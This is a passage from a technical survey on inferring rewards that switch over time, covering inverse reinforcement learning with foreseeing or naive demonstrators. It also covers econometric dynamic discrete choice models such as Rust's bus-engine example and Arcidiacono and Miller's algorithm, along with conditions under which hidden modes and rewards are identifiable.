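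In the walker's two-junction route from the discussion of inverse action-value iteration, only a left turn at the first junction leads to the second. With γ = 0.9, the naive equation gave a difference of 1.21 between the immediate rewards for left and right at the first junction. Now suppose she may change modes between the junctions with probability 0.2, and the second junction has no value to her in the other mode. Under the foreseeing equation, the discounted value of reaching the second junction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.79 instead of 0.99, so the immediate rewards must differ by 1.41. Her observed turns have the same probability under both equations.

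For such models, it would make sense to fit the policies once and calculate the rewards under both assumptions. If both calculations give the same places the highest rewards, the conclusion doesn't depend on foresight. If they don't, the analyst needs other evidence about how the demonstrator plans.

Restricting the rewards makes the planning assumption testable in principle. If each place has one fixed reward, for example, a demonstrator who approaches the same site from different distances reveals how steeply value declines with distance. But a steep decline could still be due to impatience instead of foresight. Accurate recovery of the rewards in simulations can't confirm the assumption either, because Ashwood et al. and Ke et al. simulated naive demonstrators, which matched what their methods assume.

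A post on misspecified models in IRL, co-written by Owain Evans, starts from the same general difficulty, that machine learning predicts observed signals well but is less useful for determining whether the hidden variables are correct.

Assuming a naive demonstrator simplifies computation, which may explain why the assumption is popular. EM splits into separate problems because the transition matrix doesn't affect the policies and each policy depends on only one reward. With foresight, changing the transition matrix or any one reward can change the policies in every mode, so if the rewards are restricted, the analyst has to estimate all of them together with the transition matrix.

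### Foreseeing a change without welcoming it

The foreseeing equation assumes that the demonstrator accurately forecasts her changes of goal, and it adds up the rewards of whichever modes she passes through. The walker on her way to the shop therefore gives full weight to the pleasure she would later get from the park. Carroll and colleagues criticise this real-time rule as a guide for an AI assistant. A person could instead predict her later choices correctly but judge them by what she wants now, as Alice does when she asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food.

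A person's preference can change even when the reward doesn't. Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, here dividing a payoff t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person prefers to go home.

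A naive person joins a gym, expecting to exercise, and then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. A resolute person would join and exercise, by sticking to the original plan. Exponential discounting, where each step multiplies the value by the same γ, is the only kind of discounting that never produces such reversals of plan.

The naive person's behaviour could easily look like a switch between a mode that rewards fitness and one that rewards rest, although there is only one reward. Skalse and Abate prove that with non-exponential discounting, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data.

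*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) infers preferences from choices without assuming that people plan optimally. The method starts with a prior over utility functions and updates it on the observed choices, using models of planning that allow for false beliefs and for both naive and sophisticated time inconsistency. It can therefore attribute a choice to a mistake or a temptation where a model of optimal planning would treat the choice as evidence against a preference. In an experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also explained them by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This supports the method as an account of how people interpret one another, but it is only indirect evidence about how the people making the choices planned them.

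A demonstrator's route can show whether it is sophisticated. In the second grid of Nguyen and colleagues, barriers can make the demonstrator turn back. A naive demonstrator has no reason to avoid them, but a sophisticated one that cares only about its current goal would take a longer route around them. A demonstrator that follows the foreseeing equation may not mind being turned back, because reaching the start in the other mode is worth as much to it as reaching the destination in the current mode.

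### Thirst, distractions and errands

It is natural to assume foresight when someone has planned a series of goals. Somebody who means to visit the shop and then the park can choose a shop near the park. A person steering a robot arm to pick up a cup and hang it on a hook will probably avoid gripping it by the handle. Even the foreseeing equation may understate what such a person knows, since it represents her knowledge only as the probability of a switch at each step, while she may know exactly what she will do next and when.

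Distractions are closer to the naive case. A walker whose phone rings hasn't planned her route around the call. But if her phone rings every few minutes, she may know that she rarely finishes long tasks and choose shorter ones, as a foreseeing demonstrator would.

Thirst is harder to classify, because it is predictable but an animal may not anticipate it. However, an animal can behave as if it imagined being thirsty without doing so. Suppose a mouse learns by trial and error how good each action is when it is hungry, and each time adjusts its estimate towards what followed, including drinks it took after becoming thirsty. With enough experience, its estimates approach the values in the foreseeing equation, because the later modes occur in its experience as often as the transition matrix implies. A mouse that instead works out a new route from a mental map, using only its present needs, would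 be naive. So naivety isn't necessarily the simpler assumption about an animal's mind. Naivety may be a better assumption in a new maze than in a familiar one, and the mice that Ashwood and colleagues studied had only seven hours in theirs.

The clearest sign of foresight would be preparation for a later goal. Suppose a hungry mouse can choose between two equally good feeders at the same distance, and always becomes thirsty one step after eating. Water is then worth 4 to it. One feeder is one step from the water port and the other is six steps away. A naive mouse chooses each feeder half the time, whatever its discount factor. A foreseeing mouse with γ = 0.95 values the feeder near the water at 0.95 × (4 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.95⁶) = 0.82 more than the other, so it chooses that feeder 69 percent of the time.

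An analyst could still explain this by assuming that the hungry mouse gets a slightly larger reward at the first feeder. Moving the water port next to the other feeder would test that explanation. Once it has learned the new layout, a mouse that foresees its thirst should choose the first feeder only 31 percent of the time, whereas a mouse that prefers the food there should still favour it. The experimenter would also have to let the mouse drink beforehand, because a mouse that is already a little thirsty has a reason to stay near the water even without foresight.

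A second experiment could change how long modes last without changing any rewards. If interruptions raised the probability of the walker's mode ending at each step from 0.2 to 0.4, the value of the site five steps away would fall from 0.25 to 0.06 for a foreseeing walker who had learned about the change, but stay at 0.77 for a naive walker. Ordinary impatience would not depend on the rate of interruptions, so this experiment could separate foresight from heavy discounting, which a single recording can't do.

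## Serially correlated unobserved states in econometric choice models

Econometricians have long studied agents who know a persistent state that the analyst can't observe, and they usually assume that these agents anticipate how it will change. Their standard tool is the dynamic discrete choice model, in which a forward-looking agent picks one of a few actions in each period. Inferring the agent's costs from its choices is the same problem as inferring a demonstrator's reward. Some econometric methods are useful for switching rewards because they can handle a demonstrator who plans for its own switches, which most IRL methods can't.

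### When to replace a bus engine

The textbook chapter *Dynamic Discrete Choice* builds its account on a model that John Rust published in 1987. It describes Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for every bus whether to keep the engine or replace it. In a simple version of the model, the rewards are

r(x, keep) = −c x

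r(x, replace) = −R

where x is the mileage since the last replacement, measured in bands, c is the running cost per band, and R is the cost of a replacement. Replacing the engine returns the mileage to zero. If Zurcher keeps it, the mileage rises by zero, one or two bands by the next month.

If the payoffs had only these terms, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage. But he replaced engines at widely varying mileages, according to the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*. Rust therefore added to each action's payoff a shock ε(a) that Zurcher sees and the analyst doesn't. For example, a replacement is cheaper in a month when a mechanic is free.

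Rust also assumed conditional independence, which means that

P(x′, ε′ | x, ε, a) = g(ε′ | x′) P(x′ | x, a)

where g is the distribution of next month's shocks. This rules out two things. This month's shocks can't help to predict next month's once the mileage is known, and they can't affect the mileage except through Zurcher's choice. If the shocks also follow an extreme value distribution, his choices follow a Boltzmann policy that depends only on mileage, and the likelihood of a bus's history is a product with one factor per month. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say that the reasons for it are computational.

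### A fault the analyst doesn't know about

Suppose some engines have a fault that Zurcher can hear but the records don't show. The fault lasts until he replaces the engine, so it violates conditional independence.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose he considers only the current month's costs. Each mileage band adds 1 to the running cost, a fault adds 2, and a replacement costs 3. The log-odds that he replaces an engine are then the band number, plus 2 if the engine is faulty, minus 3. Half of all engines have the fault from the start, and an engine he keeps moves up one band each month.

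| Mileage band | Replacement rate, sound engines | Replacement rate, faulty engines | Share of remaining engines with the fault | Replacement rate, all engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | 50% | 88% | 17% | 57% |

The analyst sees only the last column. There, the log-odds of the overall rate rise by about 0.53 per band, so the analyst underestimates the growth in running costs by about half. Zurcher has already replaced most of the faulty engines by the third band, which makes high mileage look cheaper than it is.

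Part of this error would occur even without persistence. If faults came and went at random each month, half the engines in every band would be faulty, and the overall rates would be 31, 50 and 69 percent. The analyst would estimate a running cost of 0.80 per band and a replacement cost of 1.6. The true figures are 1 and 2, if the average cost of the faults is deducted from the cost of replacement. Both estimates are a fifth too small, which is harmless because the size of a reward can't be separated from the noise scale. With lasting faults, the estimates are 0.53 and 1.33, so their ratio is wrong too. The analyst would think Zurcher is indifferent between keeping and replacing an average engine at 2.5 bands instead of 2.

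### How the two vocabularies correspond

The simplest lasting difference between people is one that never changes. According to Domnisoru's *Lecture 5. Heterogeneity, Mixture Distributions and the Expectation Maximization Algorithm*, early studies that followed the same people over time assumed a particular distribution for these permanent differences. In *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models for Duration Data*, Heckman and Singer (1984) avoid this by representing the distribution as a short list of types and estimating each type's share of the population together with the other parameters. This is the mixture of fixed types described earlier, applied to data such as how long people stay unemployed.

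| What the analyst can't see | Example for a bus | Econometric term | IRL counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something new each period | A mechanic is free this month | Independent taste shock | Noise in the Boltzmann policy |
| Something permanent | The bus always runs on a hilly route | Permanent unobserved heterogeneity | Type |
| Something that lasts for a while | A fault develops | Serially correlated unobserved state | Mode |

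The likelihoods correspond closely, but a mode only determines which reward the demonstrator pursues, whereas an econometric hidden state can also affect how the observed state changes. For example, Zurcher might put faulty buses on shorter routes. Suppose a sound bus moves up a mileage band in a given month with probability 0.6 and a faulty one with probability 0.2. A month without a move then doubles the odds of a fault, because its probability is 0.8 for a faulty bus and 0.4 for a sound one. In the hidden Markov reward model, the probabilities of moves between observed states cancel when the analyst compares sequences of modes. Here they depend on the hidden state and don't cancel, so leaving them out discards evidence about the fault.

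The agent's actions can also change the hidden state, as when a new engine removes the fault. *Relaxing Conditional Independence* (Miller, 2023) uses the example of a worker who doesn't know how well a job will suit her. Her pay depends on how good the match is, a trend over her career, and chance. She learns about the match by working in the job, so her choice of job determines which of her hidden beliefs change.

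The largest difference is usually that the decision-maker looks ahead. Zurcher would know that a fault is likely to last, and would allow for that when deciding whether to wait another month.

### Arcidiacono and Miller's algorithm

*Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) presents the econometric method closest to EM for switching rewards. Its hidden state can be permanent or follow a Markov chain. According to an earlier draft, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2007), previous work had mostly kept to permanent states because models with changing ones took too long to compute. Arcidiacono and Miller borrowed their treatment of changing states from macroeconomic models in which an economy switches between regimes.

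The algorithm starts with a guess at the cost parameters, the transition matrix of the hidden state, and the conditional choice probabilities, which here are the probabilities of replacing an engine at each mileage in each hidden state. It then repeats four steps.

The first is to compute the responsibility g(t, m) of each hidden state for each month of a bus's history, using the forward-backward pass.

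The second is to update the transition matrix from the expected numbers of moves between hidden states, exactly as in EM for switching rewards.

Next, the algorithm updates the conditional choice probabilities. One way is to take weighted frequencies from the data:

π(replace | x, m) = Σ g(t, m) [1 if replaced, otherwise 0] / Σ g(t, m)

where both sums run over the months in which a bus had mileage x. Zhu and colleagues' hierarchical inverse Q-learning estimates each mode's policy from action frequencies in much the same way. The other way is to compute the probabilities from the model itself, using the latest cost parameters.

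The last step is to choose the cost parameters that maximise the weighted likelihood, Σ g(t, m) ln π(a | x, m). This is the reward problem in ordinary EM, but computing π requires the value of the future. Solving the decision problem again for every trial set of costs would be slow, so Arcidiacono and Miller calculate that value from the choice probabilities, as Hotz and Miller (1993) first did.

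### Reading the future from choice probabilities

Under a Boltzmann policy, the logarithm of an action's probability equals its value minus the value of the state. Rearranged for next month's mileage x′, this gives

V(x′, m) = Q(x′, m, replace) − ln π(replace | x′, m)

apart from a constant. Replacing the engine resets the mileage, so the first term on the right is the same for every x′. It cancels when the analyst compares keeping the engine now with replacing it now, which leaves

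Q(keep) − Q(replace) = r(keep) − r(replace) − γ Σ ln π(replace | x′, m) [P(x′ | x, keep) − P(x′ | x, replace)]

An engine that Zurcher is unlikely to replace next month must therefore be valuable. Suppose he replaces an engine this month with probability 0.2. If he keeps it, the probability that he replaces it next month is 0.30, compared with 0.05 for a new engine. With γ = 0.9, keeping the old engine lowers his future value by 0.9 × ln (0.30 / 0.05) = 1.61. Keeping it is still worth ln (0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 more to him overall than replacing it. His immediate payoff from keeping it must then be higher by 1.39 + 1.61 = 3.0, which is how much more a replacement costs than another month with the old engine.

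This calculation keeps the hidden state fixed. If the state can change, ln π(replace | x′, m) is replaced by the average of ln π(replace | x′, m′) over next month's hidden states m′, weighted by the transition probabilities τ(m′ | m). This assumes that Zurcher foresees the changes, as in the foreseeing equation. Kalweit and colleagues' inverse action-value iteration relies on a similar relation, but Zhu and colleagues use it without assuming that the demonstrator foresees changes in the hidden state.

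Foresight normally prevents EM from splitting into separate problems, but Arcidiacono and Miller make the split possible by holding the probabilities of future choices fixed while they estimate the cost parameters. They then update those probabilities and repeat the estimation.

The drawback is that the algorithm no longer maximises the likelihood in the ordinary way. It looks for a set of costs and choice probabilities that are consistent with each other, and there may be several such sets. Arcidiacono and Miller's *Supplement* (2011) proves that, if the model is identified, the solution with the highest likelihood approaches the true values as the sample grows. An analyst should therefore use several starting points here too.

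The shortcut is simplest when some action wipes out the effects of earlier choices, such as replacing an engine or leaving a market permanently. The 2007 draft extends it to cases where two different first choices can lead to the same state a few periods later. For example, suppose a woman's wages depend on her work experience and on whether she worked in the last period. If she works for one period and then rests for two, she ends up in the same state as if she had rested, worked and rested again. The analyst can therefore compare working now with resting now along these two sequences, without solving her decision problem for the rest of her life.

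Many mazes also have this property, because an animal ends up in the same place whether it steps left and comes back or steps right and comes back. IRL could therefore use the same shortcut for a demonstrator that foresees its switches, as long as the demonstrator takes each of these steps often enough for the analyst to estimate their probabilities in every mode.

### Simulated buses and markets

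Arcidiacono and Miller tested the method on simulated data. In the bus experiment, each bus has an observed characteristic with 101 possible values and one of two hidden states, both drawn with equal probabilities. Each bus starts with zero mileage and runs for 30 periods, but the analyst sees only the last 20. A logit model with 36 coefficients gives the choice probabilities and lets the replacement rate vary flexibly with mileage, time, the observed characteristic and the hidden state.

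They compared the shortcut with full-information maximum likelihood, which solves the decision problem exactly, and with an estimate that ignores the hidden state. In another version, the replacement cost drifts over time, with each period's value equal to 0.7 times the last plus a random draw with standard deviation 0.5. But a bus's hidden state never changes during the simulation, so in IRL terms the bus experiment tests whether the method can recover types rather than modes.

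The entry game does test switching. In each period, firms decide whether to operate in a market. Their profits depend on the number of rivals and on hidden demand, which moves between five levels according to a Markov chain. Each market starts with no firms, and the analyst doesn't see the first ten periods. Arcidiacono and Miller compare several ways of estimating the choice probabilities, including a two-stage method that estimates them first and the costs afterwards. That method resembles running EM on each mode's action frequencies and calculating the rewards once at the end.

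The paper concludes that the algorithms did well on both computing time and precision. The 2007 draft reaches a similar conclusion using a smaller entry game, with at most two firms per market and two levels of demand. The method gave precise estimates even of the transition probabilities of demand in this game. The draft's other experiment is about teenagers who decide whether to stay in school and use drugs, and who learn how much they enjoy drugs only by trying them. The shortcut gave estimates similar to those from full-information maximum likelihood, with little loss of precision.

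These results show that the algorithm can recover a hidden process when the data follow the assumed model. The entry game is easier than most IRL problems because the analyst observes a price that rises and falls with hidden demand. A recording of a mouse rarely includes a comparable measure of thirst, so the analyst usually has to infer thirst from the mouse's actions alone.

### Records that begin in the middle

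An analyst's data often start after the behaviour begins. Suppose the bus company started keeping records when the engines in the example had reached the third mileage band. By then, only 17 percent of the remaining engines have the fault. An analyst who knows that half of all engines start out faulty, and assumes that half of the remaining ones are too, would expect Zurcher to replace 69 percent of them. He replaces 57 percent, so the analyst would have to attribute the gap to an error in the costs.

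The observed state at the start of the record is partly a result of earlier choices, and those choices depended on the hidden state. Econometricians call this the initial conditions problem. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* lists it, along with permanent heterogeneity, among the problems dynamic structural models share with other models of discrete choice.

Arcidiacono and Miller's solution is to let the probability of each starting state depend on what the analyst sees in the first period. For the buses, a logit model predicts the hidden state from the mileage and the observed characteristic. (The printed likelihood puts this probability inside the product over the 20 periods, which would count it 20 times. According to the supplement's own description, it should count once.)

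For the entry game, they first predict the number of firms in a market from its observed characteristic. A market with more firms than predicted has probably had high demand, so the difference between the actual and predicted numbers helps estimate the starting level of demand. This adds eight parameters.

The hidden Markov reward model usually has the same starting probabilities ρ(m) for every trajectory. This is reasonable if the experimenter places each animal at a random point, but less so if the recording starts wherever the animal happens to be. A mouse that is at the water port when the camera starts is more likely than average to be thirsty. Letting ρ depend on the first observed state would account for this, but would add parameters.

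The problem matters more the longer the hidden state lasts. For the walker who switches between two goals with probability 0.2, the influence of her first goal shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each junction and falls below one percent after ten. If a person's type is fixed, its influence never shrinks, so the problem is worst for short records of people with lasting differences.

### Hidden states that vary continuously

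A fault may get worse gradually instead of being present or absent. As Miller notes, dropping conditional independence then brings back a problem of multiple integration. The analyst can average over each month's shock separately when the shocks are independent. If a hidden state persists, however, the probability of 20 months of choices is an average over every path the state could have taken. A forward pass can compute this average when the state has a few discrete levels, but a continuous state has infinitely many.

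*Patents as Options* (Pakes, 1986) studies owners who must pay a fee each year to keep a patent in force. The analyst sees only how long each owner kept paying. The patent's earnings are hidden and change as the owner learns more about the invention.

Suppose the renewal fee is 1 and the patent will earn 0.5 this year. Next year it will earn 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The fee will again be 1, and the patent will then expire. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance to renew next year is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 1.62. Paying this year's fee is worth 0.5 − 1 + 1.62 = 1.12, so the owner renews. An analyst who assumed that the owner ignores future earnings would wrongly conclude that the patent earns at least 1 this year.

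Because the probability of a full renewal history has no simple formula, Pakes simulated many patents and chose the parameters for which the simulated patents lapsed at about the same ages as real ones. He concluded that owners apply for patents while still very uncertain about their value. Most patents turn out to be worth little, and a few are worth a great deal.

Norets (2009) developed a Bayesian method for such models. It treats the hidden state in each period as another unknown and draws it by Gibbs sampling, as Michini and How do with goal labels. The sampler draws a hidden path that fits the current parameters and the observed choices, then draws new parameters given that path. Rawat and Rust explain that this also lets researchers relax the extreme value assumption. The algorithm can update the action values alongside the sampling, so it doesn't have to solve the decision problem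 from scratch in each round.

Rawat and Rust also mention a recursive method by Reich (2018), which integrates over the hidden state one period at a time. They consider such methods efficient but still burdensome for estimation.

Blevins (2016) uses a particle filter, which replaces the exact average over hidden states with an average over many guesses, called particles. Suppose an engine has little wear in 600 of 1,000 particles and is badly worn in the other 400. Zurcher would keep an engine with little wear with probability 0.9 and a badly worn one with probability 0.3, so the estimated probability that he keeps this one is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If he does keep it, the algorithm draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, in proportion to the probability of that choice under each, so about 818 have little wear. It then moves each particle forward by a month, with some random wear,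 and repeats the calculation. Multiplying the monthly probabilities gives the likelihood.

The same filter could track thirst or fatigue that builds up gradually, which a short list of modes can only approximate. The analyst would still have to specify how thirst changes over time and, if the animal foresees these changes, solve its decision problem for every level of thirst.

Connault's *Hidden Rust Models* returns to discrete hidden states but places few restrictions on them. The agent solves a decision problem of the kind Rust studied, and the analyst sees only part of its state. The visible part generally isn't Markov, even though the full state is. In the engine example, last year's choices help to predict this month's even if the analyst knows the current mileage, because those earlier choices carry information about the fault. A hidden-mode decision process with a foreseeing demonstrator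 is the special case in which the hidden part affects only the reward.

### Faster estimators for fixed types

Much recent work reduces the computation needed to estimate hidden heterogeneity, usually in the form of fixed types. *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) uses a reinforcement learning method that estimates values directly from the recorded successor of each state, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities. The paper combines this method with EM to allow for permanent differences between agents. Extending it to switching modes would take more work, because the data don't record the hidden part of the next state.

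Rawat and Rust describe an application that is closer to current machine learning. Lee and colleagues (2026) study readers who decide whether to continue with a serialised story, and use neural networks to infer rewards from the text of the chapters. Their model also allows for hidden differences between readers. They use the estimates to predict the effect of moving a publisher's paywall, and conclude that the publisher should charge for the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free.

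EM with several types is slow if the analyst has to solve the decision problem for each type in every round. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, stop the solver after a few steps and go on to the next round. They prove that this doesn't change the final estimates for a common class of models, in which the payoffs are weighted sums of known features. Early stopping cut computing time by up to 26 percent in a simulated single-agent problem, and by about 58 percent in a simulated game with a different estimator, efficient pseudo-likelihood.

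They also applied the method to household purchases of cola. Estimating a model with ten hidden types took 4.8 minutes on average. Compared with that method, a model without hidden types estimated that households' response to price was up to about 85 percent weaker, and that the compensation they would need for a soda tax was up to about 90 percent lower. The true figures are unknown, but the differences between the two models are large enough to change a decision about the tax.

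Each household's type is fixed in this model. If a household buys more cola in the summer or gives it up for a while, the model can explain the change only through prices, observed circumstances or chance. Arcidiacono and Miller's method could allow types to change, but the analyst would also need to estimate how often they do.

### Instruments instead of a hidden process

All of these methods require the analyst to describe how the hidden state behaves. Berry and Compiani (2023), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models*, instead use an instrument, a variable that affected the agent's past choices but is unrelated to the agent's present hidden state.

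Suppose that ten years ago, a lottery exempted half the towns in a region from the licence fee for opening a cinema. Today, 60 percent of the exempt towns and 40 percent of the others have an established cinema. Across all the towns, 85 percent of established cinemas stay open next year, while a new one opens in 15 percent of the towns without one. Part of this 70-point gap arises because the owners of established cinemas have already paid the cost of opening. The rest arises because cinemas opened in towns where people liked films, and people there still like them.

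The lottery was unrelated to local taste, so any difference between the two groups of towns must come from the established cinemas. If 55 percent of the exempt towns and 45 percent of the others have a cinema next year, a 20-point difference in established cinemas has produced a 10-point difference in open ones. Having an established cinema therefore raises the probability of an open cinema next year by 50 points instead of 70, and the analyst can calculate this without modelling how taste changes.

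This simple division works because the example assumes that an established cinema has the same effect in every town. Without such an assumption, the data and the instrument are usually consistent with a range of policies. Berry and Compiani look for every set of costs that could explain at least one of these policies, so the result is a range of possible costs. Inferring costs from a policy also requires some account of what the firm expects, because a firm that foresees a decline in demand behaves differently from one that doesn't.

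In animal studies, an experimenter can create an instrumental variable by placing a mouse at a random point in a maze. The placement affects where the mouse will be a minute later but not, at least at first, what it wants. The analyst could use this to separate the effect of location from the effect of thirst, as long as being moved doesn't frighten the mouse into a different mode.

Past choices can sometimes serve as instruments too. Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, studies people who choose whether to work and how much to spend. If changing jobs is costly, last year's employment affects this year's, but given whether a person works now, last year's employment normally has no direct effect on spending. The method first uses EM to estimate each person's fixed type, which takes more than six observations per person, and then uses last year's employment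 as the instrument.

This works only if the remaining shocks are independent from year to year. If someone spends more and works less for several years because of an illness the analyst can't see, the illness also affected last year's employment, so the instrument is invalid. Fixed types remove only the permanent part of such differences, so an analyst who suspects changing modes would have to model them before relying on past choices.

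## When the modes and their rewards can be recovered from data

Modelling an agent's changing modes is worthwhile only if the data can determine them. Econometricians call a model identified when no two sets of parameters produce the same distribution of data, so unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. When the reward switches, the analyst has to check whether the recorded choices determine each mode's policy and the switching probabilities, and then whether each policy determines a reward. In simple settings the choices usually determine the modes, but the policies never determine the rewards without further assumptions.

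### Three turns in a row

Suppose the analyst knows that the walker has two goals and gives up either one with the same probability p, but doesn't know p or how often she turns left in each mode. There are three unknowns, but observing one turn per person gives only one number, the share of left turns, which is 0.5. Left-turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 fit this share, and so do 0.7 and 0.3.

Three consecutive turns are enough to recover p and the two left-turn probabilities. In the earlier table, neighbouring turns agree at a rate of 0.692 and turns two junctions apart at 0.615, which exceed the chance rate of 0.5 by 0.192 and 0.115. Each extra junction multiplies the excess by 1 − 2p, so 1 − 2p is 0.115/0.192 = 0.6 and p is 0.2. Two turns made in the same mode would have an excess of 0.192/0.6 = 0.32, which is half the square of the difference between the two left-turn probabilities. That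 difference is therefore 0.8, and since the probabilities average 0.5, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

If the walker can be more likely to leave one goal than the other, there is a fourth unknown, and comparing pairs of turns is no longer enough to determine them all. For example, a second walker turns left with probability 0.83 on the way to the shop and 0.01 on the way to the park. She leaves shop mode with probability 0.16 and park mode with probability 0.24. Half her turns are left turns, and at every distance between two turns, hers agree exactly as often as the first walker's. But she makes three left turns in a row 24 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the first walker, and this frequency provides the information needed to determine the fourth unknown.

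Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, prove that the joint distribution of three consecutive choices between two actions determines almost every two-mode model. They assume that the number of modes is known, that the modes occur in their long-run proportions, and that each choice depends only on the mode, as in a town of identical junctions. "Almost every" means that the exceptions satisfy an exact equation, so parameters drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception.

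Their proof treats the three turns as separate measurements of the mode at the middle junction, because the turns are independent given that mode. If the first walker is heading for the shop at the middle junction, the turns before and after it are each left turns with probability 0.74. If she is heading for the park, that probability is 0.26. A theorem by the statistician Joseph Kruskal shows that a table of three such measurements has only one possible breakdown into modes, provided the measurements distinguish the modes well enough. With only two measurements, there are always several possible breakdowns.

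With p = 0.5, both probabilities are 0.5, so the neighbouring turns carry no information about the middle mode. The two rows of the transition matrix are then identical, so the matrix no longer has full rank. Any pair of left-turn probabilities that averages 0.5 fits the data equally well. The method also fails if both modes have the same policy, or if one of them never occurs.

The theorem holds for values of p close to 0.5, but in practice they are nearly as bad as the exceptions. With p = 0.45, a goal lasts 2.2 junctions on average, and turns two junctions apart agree only 0.32 percentage points more often than chance. An analyst would need about 98,000 separate walks for the excess to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 70 when p = 0.2.

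The required number of consecutive choices grows with the number of modes. With two actions, three modes require five choices and five modes require nine. More actions reduce the number needed, because each choice then gives more information about the mode. With four actions, three choices are enough for up to four modes and five choices for up to ten. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives explicit conditions for three measurements of one hidden condition. Every mode must have a nonzero probability. In two of the measurements, no mode's distribution may be a weighted combination of the others', and in the third, any two modes must have different distributions. The analyst can then calculate the parameters by finding polynomial roots and solving linear equations.

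No amount of data can determine which label belongs to which mode. Five modes can be labelled in 120 ways, all with the same likelihood. This is harmless in a single maximum likelihood fit, but Allman and colleagues warn that it can cause serious problems in Bayesian work. If a Gibbs sampler swaps the labels of the walker's two goals halfway through a run, averaging over the run gives a left-turn probability of 0.5 for both. An analyst who fits separate models to two mice also has to match one mouse's modes to the other's.

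### When choices depend on the place

In a maze, an animal's choice depends on its location as well as its mode, and the choice also affects its next location. Allman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proved identifiability for observed Markov chains governed by a hidden regime. *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008) proves it for some of these models. The analyst needs records of many independent agents, showing each one's actions and observed states for five consecutive periods, or four if the law of motion is the same in every period. Under the conditions below, these records determine the policy in each hidden state and how the hidden and observed states change. The hidden state may depend on earlier actions, as when a new engine removes a fault.

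Hu and Shum assume that the observations and hidden state together follow a Markov chain, and that last period's hidden state affects this period's observations only through this period's hidden state or last period's observations. Earlier and later observations must also carry enough information to tell the hidden states apart. The analyst needs a rule for numbering the hidden states consistently, such as ordering them by the median mileage they lead to next month.

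Their remaining condition usually rules out switching rewards. Suppose a bus is in mileage band 3 or 4 this month and was in band 2 or 3 last month, with no replacement in between. For each hidden state, the analyst can form the ratio

[P(3 → 3) × P(2 → 4)] / [P(3 → 4) × P(2 → 3)]

The proof requires that some ratio of this kind differs between any two hidden states. Suppose sound buses move up by zero, one or two bands with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and faulty buses do so with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio is 0.2 × 0.4/0.4² = 0.5 for sound buses and 0.5 × 0.1/0.4² = 0.31 for faulty ones, so the condition holds.

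Now suppose the fault raises Zurcher's costs but doesn't affect the mileage. In Hu and Shum's full formula, each of the four factors also includes the probability of this month's decision to keep or replace the engine. That probability depends on this month's band and the fault, not on last month's band, so it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and cancels. The ratio is then the same for sound and faulty buses, however differently Zurcher treats them. Likewise, the ratio doesn't vary between modes that differ only in their rewards.

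Hu and Shum find this problem in their own version of the bus model, where they say their condition "is not assured" if the hidden state affects only the payoff of keeping an engine. The condition holds if the hidden state affects the mileage instead. Bunting (2023) points out in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* that the theorem therefore can't identify permanent types from differences in their choices alone.

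The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so modes that violate them may still be recoverable. The walker's modes, for example, change only her reward, and three turns determine them. The same argument extends to some mazes. Suppose an animal repeatedly passes through the same three cells in succession, and its movements are unreliable enough that any action could have taken it from each cell to the next. Across all these passes, the analyst divides the frequency of each action sequence by the probability that it would produce those moves. The result is a table like the walker's, with three independent measurements of the middle mode. Kruskal's theorem then recovers two modes if their policies differ in all three cells and the transition matrix has full rank.

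In a maze where every move succeeds, a left turn and a right turn lead to different cells, so this argument doesn't apply. The analyst may still be able to recover the modes by restricting the rewards, as Michini and How do with single-cell subgoals.

### Types that never change

For fixed types, the standard result comes from Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009). According to Hu and Shum, an earlier version uses six periods of data to recover how each type behaves and how its observed state changes. Bunting describes the main condition as "enough variation" in behaviour. In a model of careers, for instance, workers with different hidden abilities would have to respond differently enough to changes in wages. Kasahara and Shimotsu acknowledge that this condition can't be tested with the data. In general, their result gives only a lower limit on the number of types.

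Varying the circumstances helps because a person's type stays the same across all their choices. Suppose a town has eight types of walker. If all the junctions are alike, only the number of left turns matters, and the model has 15 unknowns (eight turning probabilities and seven population shares), so the analyst needs at least 15 turns from each person. If the types have different turning probabilities at different junctions, Allman and colleagues' results show that seven turns are generally enough. The turns can be years apart and in any order.

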